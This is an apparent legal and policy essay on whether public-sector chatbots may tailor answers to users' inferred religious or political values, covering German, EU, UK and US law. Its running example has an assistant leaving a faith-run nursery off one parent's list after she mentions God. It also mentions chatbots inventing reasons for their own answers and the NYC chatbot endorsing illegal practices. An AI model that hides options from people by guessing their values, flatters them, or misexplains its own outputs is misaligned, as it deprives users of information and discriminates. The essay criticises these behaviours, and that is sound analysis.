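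In June 2002, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court partly upheld a religious movement's complaint about government statements, though the press reported the decision as a victory for the government. The court treated religious neutrality as central to the freedom of religion in Article 4 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. But, as *Between Law and Necessity* explains, it held that public warnings do not generally breach that neutrality, and that the government could issue them without a specific statute. It accepted the word "sect" but upheld the complaint about the words "destructive" and "pseudo-religious" and the charge of manipulation (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2002). The state may criticise a religious group, but it must show restraint and may not defame the group or distort the facts about it.

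On the same day, the court rejected a complaint from winegrowers whose sales had collapsed after the health ministry listed wines that contained glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. *Protective Declarations Against Scientology as Unjustified Detriments to Freedom of Religion* compares the two decisions. The wine list did not infringe the growers' freedom to do business because it was information relevant to the market. The state had to be accurate in both cases, but it had to show restraint only when it spoke about religion.

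In both cases the government issued warnings but no orders, so people remained free to meditate with the Osho movement or drink the wine. The court still examined the warnings because official information can infringe a basic right indirectly, by influencing how other people behave. This reasoning matters for chatbots because their answers are also only information.

Whether the state should discuss religions in public at all is still disputed. In *Leela Förderkreis e.V. and Others v. Germany* (2008), the Osho associations argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the warnings had interfered with their right to manifest their beliefs. The majority found that the German proceedings had taken too long, but that the warnings did not violate freedom of religion. One judge, dissenting in part, thought the state should not take part in public discussion of beliefs, at least without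 data on specific risks. That goes too far if a group is harming children, but it is a sensible default for a childcare assistant. The assistant can report that inspectors found too few staff at the faith-run nursery, as it would for any nursery, but it has no reason to add that some people find the place narrow-minded.

Two other provisions of the Basic Law bear on the hidden nursery. Article 3(3) forbids the state to favour or disadvantage anyone because of their faith. Under a clause carried over from the Weimar constitution of 1919, nobody has to disclose their religious convictions, and authorities may ask about membership of a religious body only if rights or duties depend on it or a statutory survey requires it. If a ministry may not ask Ruth whether she is Catholic, it presumably may not have software guess either. It could still ask what kind of nursery she wants, because that question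 is about the service, not her church membership. No German court has applied either provision to a chatbot's guesses.

For childcare, though, Germany has a more direct rule. The federal code on child and youth services lets parents choose between facilities run by different providers and requires the authorities to tell them about this right. The local authority must also tell parents who want a place what is available nearby and what educational approach each facility takes. An assistant that answered for such an authority and hid the faith-run nursery from Helen would fall short of this duty, so the conclusion hardly depends on analogy.

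### Ministers and political parties

German law is stricter about political parties than about religions. After the AfD, a right-wing party, called a demonstration under the slogan "Red card for Merkel", the education minister, Johanna Wanka, published a press release on her ministry's website in November 2015 headed "Red card for the AfD". In 2018, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the press release violated the party's right to equal opportunities under Article 21 of the Basic Law. A minister may correct false claims and defend government policy factually, but may not use the resources of her office to respond to attacks in kind.

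The court applied the same principle to Angela Merkel in 2022. On an official visit to South Africa two years earlier, she had said that the election of a state premier in Thuringia with AfD votes was unforgivable and had to be reversed. The government then put her remarks on its websites. The court held, by five votes to three, that she had spoken as chancellor rather than as a party politician and had therefore breached the duty of neutrality.

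Politicians can argue that they were speaking for their party, but everything a government chatbot writes comes from the state. If it disparaged a party, the Wanka decision would apply almost unchanged. Suppose instead that, shortly before an election, a chatbot praised home life to some parents and careers to others. It would attack no party, but the government would be using public money to win over each group of voters. In 1977 the court had already restricted government publicity in the run-up to elections. Applying that ruling to tailored answers would be a new but natural extension.

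### The Wahl-O-Mat

The most instructive case for a personalised assistant concerns the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that openly asks people for their political views. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has run it since 2002. Users mark each statement in a list "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skip it, and the tool compares their answers with those the parties gave in advance. The 2025 federal election version had 38 statements, and bpb (2025) stressed that the parties' answers and reasons came only from the parties.

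The calculation is simple. Let uᵢ be the user's answer to statement i and pᵢ the party's, with 1 for agree, 0 for neutral and −1 for disagree. The weight wᵢ is 1, or 2 if the user marks the statement as especially important. Leaving out skipped statements, the match is

Σ wᵢ (2 − |uᵢ − pᵢ|) / Σ 2wᵢ

Suppose a user agrees with one statement and marks it as important, disagrees with a second and is neutral on a third, while a party agrees with all three. The party gets 4 points for the first, none for the second and 1 for the third. That makes 5 out of a possible 8, a match of 62.5%. Two people who give the same answers and weights get the same result, whatever their religion or way of writing.

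Courts have stopped the Wahl-O-Mat twice because of how it presented the parties. In September 2008, a Bavarian court halted the version for the state election. The youth organisation that published it under licence had invited six parties and left out the ödp, a small ecological party, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008). From the 2009 European election onwards, every party with an approved list could take part, according to bpb's *Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*.

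But users did not necessarily see every party that took part. After responding to the statements, they had to choose up to eight parties, and the tool showed matches only for those. Forty-one parties stood in the 2019 European election. Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, applied for an interim order, arguing that most people would pick parties they had already heard of. On 20 May, six days before the vote, the administrative court in Cologne agreed.

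Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, sets out the court's reasoning. The limit disadvantaged smaller and lesser-known parties in practice, which at least indirectly impaired their constitutional right to equal opportunities. The agency said it did not want to issue a voting recommendation in the form of a ranking, but the court could not see why this required users to select parties first. If the tool was meant to get people to engage with the parties' positions and make a considered choice, the limit worked against that purpose.

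The agency also pointed out that users could go back and choose eight different parties at any time. The court held that this did not cure the violation, because users had to make their selection before they knew any of the match rates, so someone who agreed with Volt on almost everything had no reason to look for it. The court also did not find it credible that a change was technically impossible before the election. It added that equal opportunities in elections always take priority over cost, even if the tool had to go offline for a time.

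Stefan Marschall, a political scientist in Düsseldorf whose team helps to develop the Wahl-O-Mat, regretted the decision. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reports his objection that users chose freely and that the tool did not preselect any party. The Cologne court itself had accepted the eight-party limit in 2011, in a case about a state election in Rhineland-Palatinate. The question was close, but the later view is more persuasive, because users learn little from choosing between party names, and the tool is meant to show them what the parties stand for.

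The agency switched the tool off. A spokesman said it would consider whether to appeal or change the software, according to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019). Bonner Journalistenvereinigung's *Bonner Begegnungen* (2019) reports that the two sides settled after the tool had been offline for a few days, and that the agency agreed to show all parties at future elections. No higher court ruled on the case, so the Cologne order remains an interim decision by a court of first instance, which limits its weight as a precedent.

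A month later, the agency answered a freedom of information request about its claim that the change was impossible. Its reply, *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), says the agency meant impossible "in the conceptual and political-educational sense", not technically. The designers had built the tool to inform people through a series of active decisions, and feared that a full ranking would turn it into something that tells people how to vote. That is a reasonable worry about any system that ranks options by a person's values. The redesign kept some of the original idea. In the version that bpb's *Erklärung Wahl-O-Mat* describes, users can see their match with all the parties or with a group they choose, change their answers and weights, and compare up to three parties statement by statement.

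The change does not seem to have put people off. Users ran the tool 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, over 22% more than in 2021, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). But showing every party to everyone doesn't help voters who can't read the page. When the tool was used again for the 2026 Berlin election, Wahmkow (2026), in *Onlinetools für politische Bildung*, criticised it for offering no translations.

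The Wahl-O-Mat shows that a public body can fit its output to a person's values and remain neutral. Users state their values, the formula is the same for everyone, and since the redesign no party is hidden from users because of their answers. By the tests from the childcare example, the tool fails the same-answer test, since voters with different views get different rankings, but passes the same-options test. The Cologne court objected only to the feature that had failed the same-options test. A choice engine that ranked all three childcare schemes by what parents said they wanted would be in a similar position.

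Hiding the faith-run nursery from parents who sound secular is worse than either version of the Wahl-O-Mat that the courts stopped. In Bavaria, one party was missing for every user, so it could notice and sue. In Cologne, users made the selection themselves and could change it with a few clicks. Helen doesn't know that the assistant has made a selection for her. The court stopped the Cologne version even though users could change the list, so it is hard to see how an unadvertised chance to ask "is there anything else?" could make the assistant's selection lawful.

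This is still only an analogy, since nurseries are not parties. German courts enforce equality between parties so strictly because the politicians in charge of the state compete with the others for votes and may be tempted to make the contest unfair. A town that runs the assistant often has a similar reason to keep a rival nursery off the list, because it also runs nurseries of its own and has places to fill.

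## Can a citizen challenge tailored advice under administrative law?

Administrative law lets people ask a court whether a public body has used its powers lawfully. They usually challenge a decision, such as the refusal of a benefit, but a government assistant rarely decides anything. Suppose one assumes that Ruth, a mother, wants to stay at home, and leaves the subsidised nursery off the list of options it gives her. By the time a neighbour mentions the nursery in the autumn, its places for the year have gone. No official refused Ruth a place, because she never applied, and the chat did not change her right to apply.

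No court or ombudsman seems to have ruled yet on tailored advice from a public chatbot. Ruth's lawyer would have to argue from cases about credit scores, fraud detection, facial recognition and clerks who gave wrong answers.

### Advice that decides nothing

The lack of a decision is a serious obstacle in the United States. Federal courts generally review only final agency action, and in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court held that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A federal chatbot's list of childcare schemes has no legal consequences, so a challenge to it would probably fail before a judge considered what the list left out.

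English courts are more flexible. In *Gillick* (1985), about a health department circular on contraception, Lord Bridge said that courts may correct official advice that is wrong in law, even if it binds nobody. The UK Supreme Court built on this in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), holding that a public body that claims to set out the full legal position acts unlawfully if an omission makes its account misleading. An assistant that answers "what childcare support exists?" arguably makes such a claim. But the court was considering published policies, which are the same for every reader, and a chatbot's answer to one parent is not obviously a policy.

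Ruth would have a stronger case if a statute required the public body to inform her. The Childcare Act 2006, for example, obliges English councils to run a service that informs parents about local childcare. If a council used a chatbot to perform that duty and the chatbot omitted a nursery, she could complain that the council had breached the Act, without having to identify a decision to challenge.

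*Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a New Zealand Court of Appeal case, concerned official information that software produced without a human decision. The justice ministry's system had overwritten the dates of a man's convictions with the dates of his sentences. He sought judicial review, but the High Court held that it had no jurisdiction because filling in a report through software was "essentially mechanical" and involved no exercise of public power. If that were right, a public body could avoid review by automating its information services.

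The Court of Appeal dismissed Yorston's appeal in February 2026, largely because the ministry had already corrected the report. But according to the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, the judges were clear that the ministry controlled the system and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government reads the case as confirming that automated government systems remain open to judicial review. This helps Ruth a little, but Yorston still lost, and employers and courts act on a criminal record, while only the person who asked for a chatbot's list acts on it.

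### Can steering count as an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but the EU's Court of Justice read the word broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the Schufa ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions. A public body could make a similar argument about its chatbot.

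The court set out three conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. There is a decision, which can include a measure or the result of a calculation.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, including profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" her.

SCHUFA's scores met all three because banks relied on them heavily. The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have a duty to explain the score that it generally couldn't fulfil, and SCHUFA would have no such duty.

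Leaving the nursery off Ruth's list could meet the first two conditions, because the software selected what to show her without human involvement and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting personal preferences. The third is harder to meet. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Schufa ruling rests on a factual finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score also determined how a bank treated the applicant, whereas Ruth makes the final choice herself.

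That difference matters a lot if the assistant only puts the nursery last, because Ruth can still read to the end. It matters much less if the assistant omits the nursery, because she can't choose something she doesn't know about. Application rates could help settle this. If 40% of parents who see the full list apply for the nursery, but only 2% of those who see the shortened list do, the list largely determines who applies. The gap in protection would also be worse than in SCHUFA's case, because Ruth would have no refusal to question, as the woman who wanted a loan did.

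The effect must still be significant. In their guidelines, European data protection regulators ask whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged effect on her, or exclude or discriminate against her. Losing a nursery place for a year could well qualify, while a warmer tone or a different order almost certainly would not. So Article 22 probably covers some omissions, though no court has applied it to advice in this way.

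If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. A decision based on sensitive data, such as a guess about religion, needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tight limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data.

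Ruth could also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that neither general principles nor a complex formula is enough. The company must explain how it used this person's data, including how different data might have changed the result.

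The operator could put the parent's question to the assistant again without the remark about God. If the nursery then appeared in the answer, she would know that the remark had kept it out the first time. This test would work even though nobody can trace a language model's answer through its billions of parameters in a way that a parent would understand.

### The Dutch fraud detection system

In February 2020, the Hague District Court assessed secret software under the right to private life, which applies whether or not there is an administrative decision to challenge. The software, SyRI, linked files from Dutch public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. If it flagged someone, the authorities could keep a risk report on her for two years without telling her.

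The Dutch state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the risk model in case people changed their behavior to avoid being flagged, so The Hague District Court (2020) couldn't check this description. The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no legal effect and didn't always lead to an investigation. It left open whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied. It struck down the SyRI rules under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because they were too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion was justified. The judges were particularly concerned that the system might link people to fraud through their income or immigrant background without outsiders being able to tell.

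Ruth could borrow the argument about verification, because she can't see how the assistant has classed her. The state would also find secrecy harder to justify in her case, since it may have good reason to hide its methods from fraudsters but has little need to hide from parents how it selects nurseries. However, SyRI combined large government databases to look for wrongdoing, while the assistant reads a message that Ruth chose to send. A court would probably see the intrusion as much smaller, unless the assistant also drew on her records.

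### The duty to check software for bias

Equality law offers a more practical route in Great Britain. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality when they exercise their functions. Informing parents is one of those functions, so the duty applies whether or not the assistant makes any decisions.

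The leading case on software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Ed Bridges objected to police cameras in Cardiff that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He complained that the police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, though he didn't claim that it was. The lower court had rejected this argument because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the public sector equality duty exists to make authorities look for such evidence.

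The police had several defences, and each has a counterpart in a chatbot project:

- **Human checks.** An officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The court said that people make mistakes too, and that the check didn't tell the police whether the software was biased.
- **A trial.** The police were still testing the system. The court thought it all the more important to gather information before or during a trial. GOV.UK Chat's experimental status would therefore be no excuse.
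- **Commercial secrecy.** The manufacturer wouldn't release details of its training data. The court found this understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their duty to the manufacturer.
- **The force's own figures.** An officer had studied 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and saw no bias. But he had no figures for the people who passed the cameras without an alert, because the system deleted their data almost at once.

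Deleting conversations creates a similar problem for chatbots, because the operator can't look back to see whether the chatbot told religious parents about fewer nurseries than other parents. Unlike the police, though, the operator can easily replace the missing evidence with a paired-persona test. The court required only reasonable steps, and a test this easy to run seems to be one.

Winning on this ground wouldn't necessarily change Ruth's answer. The duty concerns how an authority reaches its policy, so an authority that had tested its assistant and seriously considered the results might lawfully keep some tailoring. It could cite the Act in its defence, because "due regard" includes considering whether people who share a religion have different needs. But the authority could meet those needs by publishing a complete list, without guessing who has them.

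### Which beliefs does the equality duty cover?

The duty covers religion, philosophical belief and the lack of either, so an atheist has the same protection as a Catholic. Employment judges developed the test for philosophical beliefs in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), about a man who believed there was a moral duty to act on climate change. A belief must be genuine, concern a weighty part of human life, be reasonably serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the present evidence. Tribunals have since accepted ethical veganism and the belief that sex is biological and immutable.

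Helen's wish for a career would almost certainly fail this test. A considered conviction that young children belong at home might pass, but loyalty to a political party usually doesn't. In Northern Ireland, a separate law extends the equality duty to political opinion. In the rest of the United Kingdom, the duty could fail to cover an assistant that tailored its answers to a person's party, unless the tailoring also followed a protected trait such as sex or age. Data protection law does protect political opinions, but it leaves a similar gap for Helen.

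Ruth may also have a direct claim for discrimination. The Act forbids public bodies and other service providers to treat someone worse because of religion, even if they intend no harm. Worse treatment based on a wrong guess about her religion can also count. She would have to show that she got a worse service and that the assistant's response to her religion was the reason. If the assistant left out the nursery, this is probably her strongest claim in Britain, because the law on discrimination in services is not limited to decisions.

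### Irrelevant considerations, unequal treatment and reasons

Lawyers who challenge a public body usually also ask whether it considered something irrelevant. If eligibility for the nursery has nothing to do with religion, Ruth can argue that the body should not have considered hers. The body would reply that her religion, though irrelevant to whether she qualifies, helps it judge what she would find useful. Under English law, a statute may require officials to consider some matters and forbid them to consider others, but they can usually choose whether to consider the rest, as long as they act rationally. Ruth's argument is therefore strongest under a statute that requires the body to inform all parents, because a guess about what she would like is then a poor reason to tell her less.

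To challenge the unequal treatment, Ruth would have to argue that it was irrational to tell Helen about the nursery and not her. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment is not a separate ground of review in English law. A competition regulator had promised one company that it would benefit if others succeeded in appealing against their fines, and later repaid that company's fine. Two other companies wanted the same treatment. The court ruled against them because the promise had been a mistake, which the regulator didn't have to repeat. Inconsistency matters only as evidence that a body has acted irrationally. Ruth can distinguish her case, since she isn't asking to benefit from a mistake made in somebody else's favour. Telling one parent about a nursery and not another, when both qualify and both asked, is hard to defend as rational.

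A right to reasons would help her less. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and where the duty exists, it normally applies to decisions rather than advice. If she asks the chatbot why it left out the nursery, it will also write a plausible explanation that may have little to do with the actual cause. She needs the operator's reasons, including its instructions to the chatbot and the results of its tests.

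### Losing money by relying on official advice

American courts have been hard on people who relied on wrong advice from an official. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder on a disability pension asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office told him the old rule, which Congress had since changed. He took extra work, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, so wrong advice can't entitle anyone to a payment that a statute denies.

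Ruth's complaint is different, because the law did offer her the nursery and the assistant left it out. *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) is closer to her case. A Social Security official wrongly told a mother that she didn't qualify for a benefit, and she left without applying. When she later applied, she received a year of back payments, the most the statute allowed. The Supreme Court refused to order the earlier payments she had missed because she hadn't filed a written application in time. An American parent who missed a cash benefit because a chatbot didn't mention it would probably lose for the same reason.

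In Britain, the doctrine of legitimate expectation sometimes lets a person hold a public body to a promise, but the promise must be clear and unambiguous. In *Martin v Chancellor of the Exchequer* (2026), judges in England and Wales refused to let a challenge to tax reforms proceed, partly because the policy documents contained no such promise of consultation. A chatbot message saying "you will receive the home-care payment" might come close to such a promise, though a disclaimer above the chat box would weaken the claim. If the chatbot doesn't mention the nursery, there is no promise to enforce, so the doctrine hardly helps against omission, the most harmful kind of tailoring.

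The government may also be able to withdraw a clear statement made by mistake. Landmark Chambers' *Significant Court of Appeal decision on incidental powers in public law* describes a 2026 case in which an official picked the wrong letter template and told an asylum seeker that he had permission to settle in Britain, when he was due only limited leave to stay. The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the Home Secretary could withdraw the letter and replace it with the correct decision. If the government can withdraw a formal letter sent by mistake, it can probably withdraw a chatbot's mistaken answer too.

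German social law offers a better remedy. It gives people a statutory right to advice about their social rights and duties. If an authority advises someone wrongly, or fails to mention an obvious option, and she loses a benefit as a result, the social courts can order it to treat her as if she had been advised properly, for example by accepting a late application as if it had arrived on time. The remedy works only if the authority can lawfully provide what she missed, so it helps a parent who missed a cash payment more than one whose child missed a year of nursery. It also suits omissions in tailored advice, because a claim can rest on bad advice without a promise or a formal decision.

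Private companies can be easier to hold to account than governments. The Decoder reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger $650.88 after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

### What agencies tell people about relying on chatbots

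The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied how federal agencies explain the law through automated tools. They use "simplexity" to describe explanations that make complicated law look simple without saying that they leave something out. They found that agencies sometimes made their guidance seem more personalised than it was, and didn't adequately disclose that people couldn't rely on it legally. They see this as unequal, because wealthy taxpayers can pay for professional advice while everyone else depends on free guidance that doesn't bind the government.

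Their work informed a 2022 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's summary, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), warns that guidance that seems personalised may lead people to rely on it too much. The full text in the Federal Register (2022) adds that users who type in their circumstances may assume the answer accounts for all of them.

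ACUS wants agencies to let people obtain a written record of the conversation with the date and time. It says agencies should also consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on the tool in good faith, and announce their position prominently. If a tool gives programmed answers, agencies should publish the questions and answers. These proposals are sensible, but they are only recommendations, and protection from penalties doesn't help a parent who has missed a benefit. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) makes recommendations on individualised guidance, including how far people can rely on it.

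New York City's chatbot for business owners shows how little a warning can do. After the city launched it in autumn 2023, reporters found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city then added a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers "as legal or professional advice" and to check them against the links provided, as quoted in THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that an official responsible for the tool had earlier mentioned the Air Canada case and said "That can't happen to government". He meant that the city had to keep people's trust. Taken literally, to mean that government can't be held to its chatbot's wrong advice as Air Canada was, the remark is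 also close to an accurate description of American law on official advice.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and singled it out as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Such a warning can at least alert a shopkeeper that an answer may be wrong, but it won't show a parent which options were left out.

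### Complaining to an ombudsman

An ombudsman may be a better choice than a court for someone who was badly informed. In Britain, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates maladministration by government departments. Maladministration includes poor communication and doesn't require an unlawful decision. Local Government Lawyer's *People with disabilities being let down by public services* describes a disabled man who missed £5,600 in employment grants because the tax authority didn't return his calls. The Ombudsman treated the failure to communicate as the injustice, and could do the same if a chatbot left a parent uninformed.

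The weakness of a complaint to the Ombudsman is that her office cannot compel the government to act. In a letter of February 2026, published by Beyond the Vote (2026), the Ombudsman, Paula Sussex, welcomed a department's apology and its acceptance that it was guilty of maladministration, but regretted that the government had rejected her proposed remedy.

### Proving that the answer was tailored

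To use any of these routes, Ruth has to show what happened, but she sees only her own answer. In England she normally has to apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months of the event at the latest. She may not hear about the nursery until after that deadline.

Even if she compares answers with Helen, any difference may be due to chance. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot answered identical questions differently. It first said it had no information about disposing of business waste, then gave a detailed reply when asked again. It also gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would hurt people with learning disabilities or limited English. These differences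 don't show that the chatbot tailored its answers to anyone's values, and a parent would have to rule out such variation before claiming that it had.

She could do so with a paired-persona test that varies only the remark about God. If the assistant leaves out the nursery in 4 of 10 runs with the remark and 1 of 10 without it, the difference could easily be luck, but luck is a very unlikely explanation if the counts are 40 of 100 with the remark and 10 of 100 without it.

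This would show that the remark affects answers in general, but Ruth may also need to show that it affected hers. Let p₁ be the share of runs that omit the nursery when the remark is there, and p₀ the share when it isn't. If the remark never makes the assistant add a nursery it would otherwise have left out, the share of omissions that the remark caused is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

With the figures above, the probability that the remark caused the omission is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4, or 75%. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so she would need a probability above one half, and the remark would have to more than double the rate of omission. If it raised the rate only from 10% to 15%, two thirds of the omissions would have happened anyway. In that case, no individual parent could show that she lost out because of tailoring, even if thousands did.

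Courts are wary of purely statistical evidence, as the case of the blue bus showed. Ruth's evidence is better than the share of buses that a company runs, because it comes from testing the very system that answered her, with her own words. But that requires the same version of the system, and records that only the operator may hold:

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with date and time | What she wrote and what the assistant left out |
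| The versions of the model, instructions and filter | Which system to test |
| The passages that the search step retrieved | Whether the nursery was missing before the model began to write |
| Any stored facts or earlier chats in the prompt | Whether her history affected the answer |
| The complete list of schemes for her circumstances | What she should have heard about |

Public bodies don't always have to keep such records. Local Government Lawyer reports that judges rejected a challenge to the British government's use of self-deleting messages because the legislation neither required it to create or retain records nor banned automatic deletion. Without a record, a dispute can depend on what people remember. *Cross-examination in judicial review*, also from Local Government Lawyer, describes a claimant who relied on a promise that a council leader had supposedly made at a meeting. Nobody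 had taken notes at the time, and the leader denied making it.

Keeping every conversation would create a different problem, since the state would hold many remarks about religion and family life. A good compromise is to let citizens keep their own conversations. Ruth could download a time-stamped transcript, as ACUS recommends, with a code for the version that answered her. The operator would archive each version of the chatbot and its index of official pages, which needn't contain anything about her. If she complained, an ombudsman or court-appointed expert could run her transcript through the archived version.

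Freedom of information requests can uncover the operator's instructions and test results, though slowly. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* reports that a tribunal ordered the British tax authority to confirm whether it held information about its use of generative AI. Letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning had made taxpayers suspicious. The tribunal thought secrecy was damaging their confidence, and that this damage outweighed the speculative harm from an answer.

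The operator's own statistics also need checking. New York's technology office said its chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had left some users' questions out of the calculation, and that including them all lowered the figures for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's reports for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors could get them by asking the same question twice.

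Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the affected person should have to test an algorithm and prove that it discriminates. Under *Bridges*, the government must do much of the testing. Under the Equality Act, once a claimant has shown facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the public body must prove that it didn't discriminate. A hundred paired runs might be enough to shift the burden of proof. But Ruth would need access to the version of the chatbot that answered her, and no one can test that version if the operator has replaced it or switched it off without archiving it.

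## What do governments' own AI rules say about neutrality and tailoring?

A parent who has missed a nursery place has to prove that an assistant tailored its answer to her. Rules for the officials who buy and run assistants might stop the tailoring before it does harm. But among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union, only the United States requires the language models its government buys to be ideologically neutral. The others have AI rules on bias, manipulation or automated decisions, and leave political impartiality mostly to older rules for civil servants.

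### The American order and its deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It lets agencies buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where good information is missing or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

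The order gave the White House budget office (OMB) 120 days, until 20 November, to explain how agencies should apply this. OMB published its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks late, on 11 December. Any request for bids or order for a language model after that date must include contract terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

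Agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, the system or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for feedback on outputs that violate the principles. If the planned use calls for it, they can also ask about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the content filters, the training steps that affect accuracy and the results of bias tests. A footnote adds that agencies may decide that public-facing models need this extra documentation, so the closer check is optional even for a chatbot that millions of citizens use.

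The memorandum gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test. A tester might ask for the case for a higher minimum wage and the case against it, then compare the quality of the two answers. Unlike a paired-persona test, this test changes the question, not the user. A model could argue both sides of every dispute equally well and still list the childcare schemes in a different order for users who mention God. The vendor's documents could then be complete and satisfactory without revealing any tailoring. The memorandum does not cover personalization, stored memories or user profiles.

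### When has a user "prompted" a judgment?

Whether the American rule allows tailoring depends mostly on its exception. If Ruth asks for the Catholic case for raising a one-year-old at home, the exception clearly covers a one-sided answer because she prompted it.

Tailoring answers to values the user has declared is nearly as easy a case. If Ruth says she would like a religious setting and the assistant lists the faith-run nursery first, it is applying her judgment without adding its own. Any sensible reading of the order allows this. It would be different if the assistant also claimed that religious nurseries give children a better start in life, because she asked only for help finding one.

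When a model infers a user's values, the text supports two readings. On the broad reading, a user prompts a judgment whenever her words cause it. Engineers call everything a user types a "prompt", and Ruth did type that God had blessed her family. But on this reading the rule would allow almost any sycophancy, since a model that flatters people is always reacting to something about them, usually something they wrote. It would forbid little more than a slant that every user receives.

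On the narrow reading, the user has to ask for the judgment. This fits the wording better, because the user must prompt the judgment itself, and because "or otherwise readily accessible" implies that she can see a judgment she has prompted. Someone who asks for the Catholic case knows what kind of answer she is getting, but Ruth doesn't know that the assistant has judged anything.

The words "readily accessible" offer another way to permit tailoring. In its instructions to the budget office, the order describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which vendors can meet by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. This makes the principle look more like a labelling rule. A company could sell the government a model with a conservative or socialist outlook if it disclosed this. By the same logic, an assistant could tailor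 its answers to inferred values if the company published its instruction to match each user's apparent outlook.

This seems too generous. A sentence in published instructions wouldn't show Ruth what the assistant guessed about her or how the guess changed her list. She might not see the sentence, because vendors give their documents to the agency that buys the model, and the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish them. If the guess came from her records, nothing she typed could count as prompting it, so the assistant would have to show her the guess itself.

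Disclosure also falls well short of state neutrality. A public body would satisfy a labelling rule if its chatbot carried a banner saying that it favours mothers who stay at home, but the body would still be promoting one idea of family life over another.

### What the order leaves out

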